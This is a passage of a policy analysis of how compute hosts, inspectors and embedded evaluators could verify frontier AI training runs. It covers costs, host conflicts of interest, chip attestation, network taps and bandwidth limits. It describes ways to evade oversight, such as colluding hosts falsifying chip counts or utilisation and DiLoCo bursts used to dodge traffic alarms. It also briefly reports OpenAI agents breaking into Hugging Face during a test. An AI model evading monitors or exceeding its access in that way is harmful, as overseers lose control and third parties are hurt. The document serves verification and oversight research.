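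Staff would be the largest direct expense. The metering software mostly exists already, because hosts need it for billing and repairs. CoreWeave also owns Weights & Biases, bought for $1.0 billion in 2025, whose software developers use to record their training experiments. In August 2026 CoreWeave said it had tracked more than a billion training runs. Most of these must be tiny, and the records belong to the customers, so CoreWeave presumably couldn't give them to a regulator without permission or a legal demand. But a host may already run software that records a customer's training in far more detail than its billing system does.

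Storing telemetry costs very little. Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips add up to 2.3 trillion readings in 30 days, or 9.3 terabytes at four bytes each. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, keeping them for seven years, the retention period in California's vetoed SB 1047, would cost under $20,000, though protecting them from intruders would cost more.

Monitoring would become expensive if it slowed the chips. A 1% slowdown would waste $17.5 million of this cluster's computing a year, more than three times the cost of the team.

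Legal liability is the hardest cost to estimate. A customer might sue over a mistaken report or a leak of its usage records, and a government might fine the host for missing a violation. If the host faced a one in 20 chance each year of a $100 million claim, the average cost would be $5 million a year, as much as the whole monitoring budget. A law that specified exactly what to report, and protected hosts that reported it in good faith, would remove much of this risk.

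### When the customer leaves

If the developer left because of the monitoring, the host would lose $4.8 million of rent for every day the cluster went unrented, nearly as much as the team costs in a year. The table shows how far monitoring would have to raise the yearly chance of losing the customer for the expected loss of rent to equal the $5 million budget. It ignores any electricity saved and assumes the next customer pays the same price.

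| Time the cluster stands empty | Rent lost | Added chance of losing the customer that costs $5m on average |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $34m | 15% |
| 60 days | $288m | 1.7% |
| One year | $1.75bn | 0.3% |

In late 2026 the first row looked the most realistic. CoreWeave had several customers waiting for each new chip, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that it could sell all its capacity but was choosing to hold some back. In the buyers' market of early 2025, a cluster might have stood empty for months. Strict monitoring is therefore easier for a host when capacity is scarce than it would be in a surplus, when the host could least afford to lose a customer.

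Even in a tight market, a frontier developer is hard to replace. Several smaller customers could rent the chips it had been using, but they would be unlikely to keep ordering new clusters.

### Choosing the least demanding host

Suppose two hosts offer the same chips at the same price, but only one monitors closely. A developer that plans to follow the rules has a mild reason to prefer the less strict host, because it avoids paperwork and keeps its usage private, and a developer that plans to break the rules has a very strong reason. Each host can therefore win business by being slightly more lenient than its competitor. Banks face the opposite pressure, since a small, suspicious customer is worth less to a bank than the fine it might bring.

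A uniform duty to monitor would help, because customers couldn't escape it by changing hosts. A host could also more easily tell customers that it had no choice, and confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires. But hosts could still compete by monitoring less closely, so the rule would have to specify details such as which readings to keep, what utilisation to assume and when a host must report an alarm.

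The duty would also have to reach beyond national borders. CoreWeave has contracted 4.6 gigawatts of power, more than 1.3 gigawatts of it outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. A duty that covered only domestic data centres would miss over a quarter of this capacity, though Congress could extend it to American companies' foreign sites.

The remaining way out is for the developer to build its own data centre. In August 2026 CoreWeave expected new capacity in Indonesia to start coming online in about 18 months, and a developer starting from nothing would probably wait at least as long. Building on the scale of a large host would also take tens of billions of dollars, since CoreWeave expects to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. Nobody would do this just to avoid a surcharge of 0.3%. But developers already have other reasons to build, such as Anthropic's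 wish to rely less on suppliers that compete with it, and monitoring only rented chips would give them one more. Applying the same duty to self-hosted chips would remove that extra reason.

Switching costs protect the host in the meantime. A developer that leaves early may have to pay for capacity it no longer uses, move huge amounts of data and adapt its software to a different cluster. These costs are highest in the middle of a contract, so the host will probably face the most pressure to be lenient when a contract is up for renewal or the customer is choosing where to expand.

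### Who should pay

If the customer paid the host directly for monitoring, a charge of 0.57 cents per chip-hour would raise $5 million a year from the cluster in the example, and the customer would hardly notice it. But monitoring could then become another service to negotiate, and a customer buying billions of dollars of computing could ask for a cheaper, less thorough version.

If hosts paid for monitoring themselves, they would have a reason to spend as little as possible on it, and the expense would be hardest on small hosts. A $5 million monitoring team would cost about 0.04% of the revenue CoreWeave expects in 2026, but more than 4% of Nebius's 2024 revenue. A rule could reduce the burden on small hosts by applying only to hosts with enough chips for frontier training, or by letting small hosts share a monitoring service.

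Government funding would stop the customer from bargaining over the budget, and taxpayers could easily afford the $50 million a year that ten teams would cost. But legislators might cut the funding in a bad year, or after lobbying by the companies under scrutiny. The government itself might also want a lenient report if the developer were an important military supplier.

An industry levy is probably the best of the four. At one cent per chip-hour, a levy on the cluster in the example would raise $8.8 million a year for a common fund, which could support the host's own monitoring and some independent checks. If the levy also covered chips that developers own, developers would have no reason to leave their hosts to avoid it. Every owner would have to declare its chip-hours, which would give the regulator another record to compare with the host's reports. Owners would have an incentive to understate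 their hours, so the collector would need to audit the declarations.

A levy, like the central pool that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors, would prevent the customer from controlling the monitoring budget, but the host would still want the customer to renew its contract.

### Would developers pay for a trusted host?

A neutral host might be able to charge more if regulators accepted its word. Suppose a regulator paused large training runs for a week to inspect them, but let a run continue if a trusted host had confirmed the developer's figures. On the example cluster, avoiding the pause would save the developer $34 million in rent, or 23% of the price of the run, while avoiding a one-day pause would save 3.3%. The developer could pay a noticeably higher price and still come out ahead, particularly if it was racing a competitor.

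No law currently gives developers this advantage. Without such a law, they would be paying for a report that nobody required and that might cause them trouble. They would also pay the premium only if regulators inspected the customers of less trusted hosts often enough to make those hosts less attractive.

Hosts already compete for independent approval. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave says it is the only provider to have earned SemiAnalysis's highest rating, Platinum, three times in a row. That rating covers things a customer wants for itself, such as fast and secure machines. An honest report to a regulator benefits mainly the public, so a developer may not value it in the same way.

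Developers with nothing to hide would be the most willing to pay for monitoring. A voluntary scheme would give regulators good reports on the companies that least needed watching, while any developer planning an undeclared run would rent elsewhere. Regulators could still benefit, because they could spend more of their time on other developers.

### Whether hosts can protect the records

A host's monitoring records are useful to a regulator only if outsiders can't read or change them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's security tests of specialist AI clouds, or neoclouds. From April to July 2026, the firm used publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old, to test 32 clusters at 25 providers.

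At some providers, the testers could see information about other customers or read their data. In the worst case, they used two accounts they controlled to show that one customer could run programs inside another's account. The usual causes were old software and designs in which a single mistake exposed everyone.

One provider's monitoring system was supposed to show each customer only its own readings, but the access key behind SemiAnalysis's dashboard could retrieve every customer's. The readings included live chip use, traffic between chips and project names, and the customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. A host would use much the same information to classify workloads. A competitor could have learned a good deal about another developer's work by renting a few machines.

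SemiAnalysis told every provider about its findings and waited to publish until each had confirmed a fix in writing or passed a new check. The examples are individual cases, so they don't show what share of hosts would fail a given test. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these companies and gains from the attention. But the providers had lent it the clusters and knew it would test them, so ordinary customers may have had worse clusters.

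Frontier developers are less exposed to these faults because they usually rent whole machines instead of sharing them. Nanos and colleagues add that these developers generally limit the host to read-only access to its own systems. That access could be enough for basic telemetry, and the limit makes tampering harder, but the developer would decide how much its monitor could see.

The article also gives a small example of a host trying to soften a report. SemiAnalysis had earlier published a finding that one provider's network had exposed other customers' machines. The provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the sentence because it might harm the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the date of the test. SemiAnalysis could refuse the provider more easily than a host could refuse its largest customer.

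A monitoring duty would therefore need a security standard, and the $5 million budget might be too low for a host that had to rebuild its systems to meet it. A host could reduce the danger by collecting fewer readings and deleting the most detailed ones once they were no longer needed, although a regulator investigating an old run might need the deleted readings.

### Public hosts

A publicly owned host wouldn't need a developer's rent to repay its lenders. But public hosts so far are either too small for frontier training or not yet built.

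California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, to widen access to computing for research that benefits the public. The law set aside no money for the cluster. A consortium is supposed to design it and deliver a report by 1 January 2027, but even that work depends on later funding. CalCompute may eventually be independent of the large AI companies, but it has no frontier runs to monitor.

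The EU's plans are much larger. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, the same number as in the running example. It wanted to raise €20 billion for them through public-private partnerships. CoreWeave alone expects to invest considerably more than that in 2026.

Europe already has one public machine that could, in principle, train a model above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, it would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP using all of its chips. Many scientific projects share the machine, so no single developer is likely to get all of it for that long.

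Public money also brings conflicts of interest. A gigafactory's private partners could include a developer that trains there, which would make the site partly self-hosted. Its public backers will want European developers to succeed and may be reluctant to interrupt a promising run. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on the largest models, so it could rely on reports from data centres it helped pay for.

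## What would make a conflicted host's reports believable?

A regulator that can't find a neutral host can still make it harder for a conflicted one to mislead. It can change the host's incentives and duties, or collect evidence that the host doesn't control. Some remedies work well against one distortion and do nothing about another, so the choice of remedy depends on whether the regulator fears that the host will keep quiet about a valued customer, be too strict with a rival, misuse monitoring data or go easy on its own runs.

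### Reorganising the host

The mildest remedy is a walled-off compliance unit, a small team inside the host that would keep the monitoring records and file the reports. The host's sales staff and AI researchers could not see the records or the reports. The system would log every search of the records, so an inspector could later check who had looked.

Such a wall mainly protects customers' data. Anthropic has agreed to a similar one with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and now has staff working inside the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what those staff are doing.

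The wall between the monitoring unit and the rest of the company does much less to prevent the unit from withholding reports of problems, because the unit's head still works for a company that loses money if its best customer gets into trouble. The unit would be more independent if only outside directors could cut its budget or dismiss its head.

A non-discrimination duty would require the host to apply the same tests to every customer and to its own AI teams. It could not, for example, assume 40% utilisation for a rival and 35% for a partner. This duty would be easier to write into law than to enforce. The host could record every alarm and why it was closed, and inspectors could check a random sample. Even then, a host that was equally lenient towards everyone would comply.

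Separating hosting from AI development would do the most to make hosts' reports believable, since no host could then build models or own shares in a customer. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft would each have to split in two, and the new cloud companies would still want to keep their largest customers. Developers could also respond by buying their own chips, unless the law stopped that too.

A narrower rule would stop a host from judging a customer it partly owns. Illinois has adopted this idea for auditors in its AI safety law, SB 315. As passed by the General Assembly, it bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The same test would exclude Amazon and Google as monitors of Anthropic, and CoreWeave as a monitor of OpenAI. But these hosts have the records, so a practical rule would have them hand the records over for someone else to judge.

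Regulators would first need to know who owns the developers. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers that are privately held to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them, but publicly traded ones will only have to name owners of 50% or more. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it would no longer have to disclose Amazon's stake of about 9% under this rule, though stock-market filings might still show it.

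### Taking decisions away from the host

A fixed reporting rule might require a host to send the same form every month for any customer that used more than ten million chip-hours. The form would give the number and type of chips, the hours used and the measured readings, and the regulator would apply its own utilisation figure. This would remove most of the host's opportunity to be stricter with some customers than others, and the host could conceal a customer's usage only by omitting or falsifying a form.

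The rule would also help a regulator decide whom to blame. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggest that a cloud company's failure to report a violation it could reasonably have detected may indicate complicity. A host could claim to have noticed nothing under a vague duty, but under this rule it couldn't plausibly claim to have overlooked ten million chip-hours on its own invoices.

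Random inspection would test whether the forms are true. Suppose inspectors check each monthly report with a 20% probability, the share of readings that engineering colleges rechecked in Gujarat. A host that lied for six months would face a 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% chance of at least one inspection. In the invented example of the host that owned shares in its customer, the penalty needed to deter silence would fall from $35 billion to about $4.7 billion, if the inspectors recognised the lie. A host that lied for only one month would face a 20% chance of inspection. But there are so few frontier runs that a regulator could inspect all of them and use random inspection only for smaller clusters.

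Inspectors could start without any new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They think most technical methods need years of research, but physical access can often substitute for them.

Paying inspectors centrally would help keep them independent, but would not do the same for the host. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

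Whistleblower protection is one of the few remedies that work much the same way whether or not the host and developer are separate companies. Baker and colleagues consider it simple and ready to use, but say its effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew independently had a 5% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one would do so would be 54% with 15 people and 14% with three.

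Illinois's law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers or violations, and from using contracts to prevent them from reporting. An engineer at a specialist host who noticed an undeclared run would not be covered and would have to rely on other laws.

The dispute over three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 shows why staff may hesitate to speak up. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva, 2026, a repost of a CNBC report). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

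### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues ask how rival governments could check each other's large-scale AI work without revealing code, data or models. They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Their methods have to withstand a government determined to cheat. A regulator watching a domestic host has an easier task, because it can compel the company to give it access.

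They break the problem into four questions that also apply to a host. Did the declared work happen as declared? Does the resulting model have the properties the rules require? Did known data centres do any undeclared work? Are there undeclared data centres? Anyone cheating will exploit whichever question the regulator checks least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. For example, perfect evidence about the chips in one building is of little use if the developer can train in another.

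### Signed logs and chip attestation

A signed usage log would make it hard for a host to rewrite its records after a customer got into trouble. Every hour, software would record which chips were running and how many operations they had performed. It would add a digital fingerprint of the previous record and sign the result with a secret key. The host would keep the records but send each fingerprint to the regulator straight away. A year later, the regulator could demand the records and recalculate the fingerprints. If anyone had changed a record, its fingerprint and all the later ones would no longer match those the regulator had received.

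The regulator still has to trust whoever made the original entry, because a host that holds the key and controls the software can sign a false record as easily as a true one. But the host would have to lie from the start, before knowing whether the lie would be useful. The cryptography is old and reliable, but no American rule requires hosts to use it for training records.

Chip attestation tries to remove the host's control over the key and the software. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip, where the owner shouldn't be able to read it. When the chip starts, a feature called *secure boot* checks that its basic software carries an approved signature and blocks any that doesn't. That software could then record traces of the chip's work and sign them with the private key. The regulator would check the signature against the manufacturer's list.

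With this method, the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer more than the host. That is awkward when the manufacturer is Nvidia, which has invested in both hosts and developers. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the power to approve software from the manufacturer to a chosen verifier. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could forge its reports, so inspectors would also have to look for physical tampering from time to time, unless the chips were completely tamper-proof.

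Parts of this already exist. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which includes secure boot. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. They also say it is still an unsolved problem to confirm which program a chip ran when its owner has deliberately disguised the code. Some chips now in use might need replacing.

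### Measuring from outside the chip

Separate monitoring devices can monitor a chip without relying on its own reports. A *network tap* copies the data passing between chips, and a secure computer checks whether the data matches the work the developer declared. An *analog sensor* measures a physical quantity, such as a server's power draw, to estimate the total computation.

The verifier needs a second step after reading the sensors, because a power reading doesn't show which program used the power. The developer would save encrypted copies of the model at regular points in its training, along with the data and code used between them. The verifier would choose some of the intervals between copies at random and rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If the results matched the saved copies, the declared work was probably real. The verifier would then add up the computation needed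 for all the declared work and subtract it from the sensors' total. A large remainder would suggest undeclared work.

The verifier needs to repeat only a little of the training. If a developer had faked 10% of the stretches of training and the verifier reran 30 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one fake would be 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%. This assumes that rerunning a fake always exposes it. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests for code and data that a developer has designed to pass verification.

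Both sides would have to inspect the devices and trust the cluster that did the rerunning. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order". They are more hopeful about a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), two groups had built prototype network taps by July 2026. These prototypes are a long way from equipment that a regulator could rely on in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

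### Slowing the traffic between chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin focus on a simpler device, a limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. When many copies of a model train together, they have to keep sharing their corrections to the model's weights, but copies that serve users don't need to communicate with one another. A strict enough limit should therefore make large-scale training too slow to be practical without affecting serving.

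They illustrate the gap with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each machine must send and receive 1.34 trillion bytes at every training step. If a step lasts ten seconds, that comes to

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes × 2 ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

A group of 72 chips serving users needs about 1.4 million bytes per second of traffic if each chip produces 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token. Training needs well over 100,000 times as much.

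The experiment used two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while generating text sent around 10 kilobytes. Generating images came closest to causing a false alarm, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes, but stayed below the proposed limit of one megabyte a second. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for loading.

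Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone for long periods. The machines exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second and set off the alarm. A fixed limit on the transfer rate would be harder to evade than an alarm. With a limit of one megabyte a second, one complete exchange would take 23 days for a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

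The limit suits a cluster whose owner claims to use it only for serving users, but it can't be used to check how large a declared training run was. It may also miss reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of the same work as serving users, and methods that train only a small fraction of the weights. It also wouldn't stop training that fits inside one group of chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their monitoring software as "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the hardware of the company under scrutiny. A regulator would need to control the network equipment or seal it against tampering, and someone would have to check for hidden cables. Without these measures, a conflicted host could falsify its traffic reports.

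### Checking one run against four records

A regulator can do a good deal with ordinary records while these technologies mature. Suppose the developer in the running example declares that its month on 100,000 H100s produced a training run of 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The host reports 72 million chip-hours. At a utilisation of 35% to 43%, that implies

0.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The declaration would be right only if utilisation had been 23%. At normal utilisation, a run of 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations would take 39 to 48 million chip-hours, which leaves 24 to 33 million unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as separate experiments or failed attempts that the developer didn't count. The figures don't prove that the run crossed the American threshold, but the regulator can use them to ask what the unexplained chip-hours were for.

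Two more records limit what the host and developer can say in reply. The manufacturer's delivery records show that 100,000 H100s went to the site, so the site could have performed at most 2.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP that month. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the whole cluster uses 140 megawatts, or about 101 gigawatt-hours over the month. The electricity company can confirm that figure, and it has no obvious reason to protect an AI developer.

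Now suppose the host colludes. It changes its invoices to show 60,000 chips, which would produce 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a believable 39% utilisation. The two companies' accounts now agree, but the delivery records show another 40,000 chips. If the host says those chips were switched off, the site should have used about 60 gigawatt-hours, but the electricity meter shows 101. If it says another customer rented them, the meter reading is consistent with that, and the regulator has to find out whether the customer is real.

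The companies could mislead the regulator more easily by reporting the true chip-hours and both falsely stating that utilisation was 23%. Chip deliveries and invoices would be consistent with that report. Metered power use might raise a doubt, but it is too imprecise a measure of utilisation to settle the question. The regulator would need to take readings from chips it trusted or rerun part of the training to see what utilisation the program normally achieves.

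When the developer hosts itself, it has no outside invoices or payments to contradict it, but the deliveries and the electricity remain.

| False statement | Honest outside host | Colluding host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40,000 of the chips were off" | Invoices expose it | Deliveries and power expose it | Deliveries and power expose it |
| "Someone else used those 40,000" | Invoices expose it | Survives unless inspectors trace the customer | Survives if the company names another of its teams |
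| "Utilisation was only 23%" | Exposed if the host measured it | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| "A third of the time went to serving users" | Traffic records cast doubt on it | Survives without a trusted traffic measurement | Survives without a trusted traffic measurement |
| "We have no other chips" | Exposed only if another host reports | Deliveries expose it, unless the chips were smuggled | Deliveries expose it, unless the chips were smuggled |

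Even if the host and developer cooperate, lies about how many chips exist are hard to sustain because outsiders sell the chips and the electricity, but it is much easier to lie about what the chips were doing. Delivery records are weaker evidence if the seller is an investor in the buyer. If a site generates its own power, the regulator has no electricity company to ask, but could check fuel purchases instead.

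### How the remedies compare

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these remedies on an AI host. "Trust" refers to the people whose honesty or competence each remedy still depends on.

| Remedy | Silence | Strictness towards rivals | Misuse of data | Leniency to own runs | Trust | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off unit | Weak | Some | Strong | Weak | Host's directors | No duty on US hosts |
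| Non-discrimination duty | Weak | Strong if inspectors see closed cases | None | Some | Inspectors | No duty on US hosts |
| Separating hosting from AI | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong if it also ends self-hosting | The new host | No US law |
| Fixed automatic reports | Some | Strong | None | Some | Host's record-keepers | No US duty for training runs |
| Random inspection | Strong | Some | Weak | Strong for chip counts | Inspectors | Possible now, not required |
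| Central payment | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | The fund | No fund for host inspections |
| Whistleblower protection | Some | Some | Some | Some | Staff who know | State AI laws protect developers' staff |
| Signed logs | Some | Weak | None | Some | Whoever makes the first entry | Technology ready, not required |
| Chip attestation | Strong if secure | Some | Some | Strong if secure | Chip manufacturer | Partial, probably breakable |
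| Taps and sensors | Strong if secure | Some | Weak | Strong if secure | Device makers, trusted cluster | Prototypes |
| Bandwidth limits | Some, for serving clusters | Weak | None | Some, for serving clusters | Whoever controls the network | Small prototype |

Misuse of data is the hardest problem to fix with better evidence, because more detailed monitoring gives the host more data to misuse. If a sealed device sent its readings straight to the regulator, the host would learn nothing extra, but it would still have the data it needs for billing.

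Fixed reports, inspection of every frontier run, and delivery and power records would together address much of a host's silence and selective strictness. These measures use existing technology, so a government could require them before anyone works out how to make chips secure. The regulator would still know little about what a run was for, and people who work for the developer know far more about that.

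### Auditors inside the developer

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's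 approval to publish.

These terms had to be negotiated. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies also choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors.

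The evaluators can also have commercial ties. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses. Faculty would fail that test for much the same reason Amazon fails the tests for a neutral host.

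OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour for six weeks. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

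Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. One researcher interviewed for the article said none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

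Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the projects as useful research but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme also supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Each company is supposed to control its models' risks, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'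 Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing.

Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo audits, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and its payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the maximum penalty for skipping the audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

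### What had happened by December 2026

Most of this was still a plan. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed Anthropic reports before it had a team inside the company, so these reviews may not have depended much on the new access. On 22 October, METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. The work under OpenAI's November agreements had barely begun, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

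An auditor with excellent access may still miss things if it lacks time and people. In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers had six days in total at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than human researchers.

### What each monitor can see

Unlike a host, an embedded evaluator can read training code and logs, test unreleased models and ask engineers why they made a decision. In the reconciliation example, it could use the logs to find out whether the missing 24 to 33 million chip-hours went to failed attempts, other experiments or a larger run than the developer declared.

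But the evaluator sees only what the developer shows it. METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it presumably relies on OpenAI to say which run that is. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave could pool their records to check whether any other job used more chip-hours than that one, though they might not recognise such a job as reinforcement learning. A host can also reveal a cluster that a developer left off the list it gave its evaluators.

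Illinois's audit requirement has a gap at the same point. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that hid the training run that crossed the compute threshold would never have to hire an auditor, but its host would have a record of the chips.

Under Anthropic's agreement, METR doesn't normally see model architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. If that exclusion covers the number of parameters, METR can't check a declared compute total using the rule of six operations per parameter for each token. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, so METR might know the size of a run but be unable to publish it. A host's confidential report to a regulator would avoid that problem.

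Hosts and evaluators could correct each other if evaluators had a right to get usage records directly from the host. A developer would then have to give its evaluators an account that matched its invoices, and a host would know that someone inside the developer could spot a false report. If the developer hosts its own run, the evaluator may be the only outsider who sees it. Neither monitor would find a data centre that the developer owned and hid from its evaluators. A regulator would need delivery records, electricity data or an employee willing to talk to find one.
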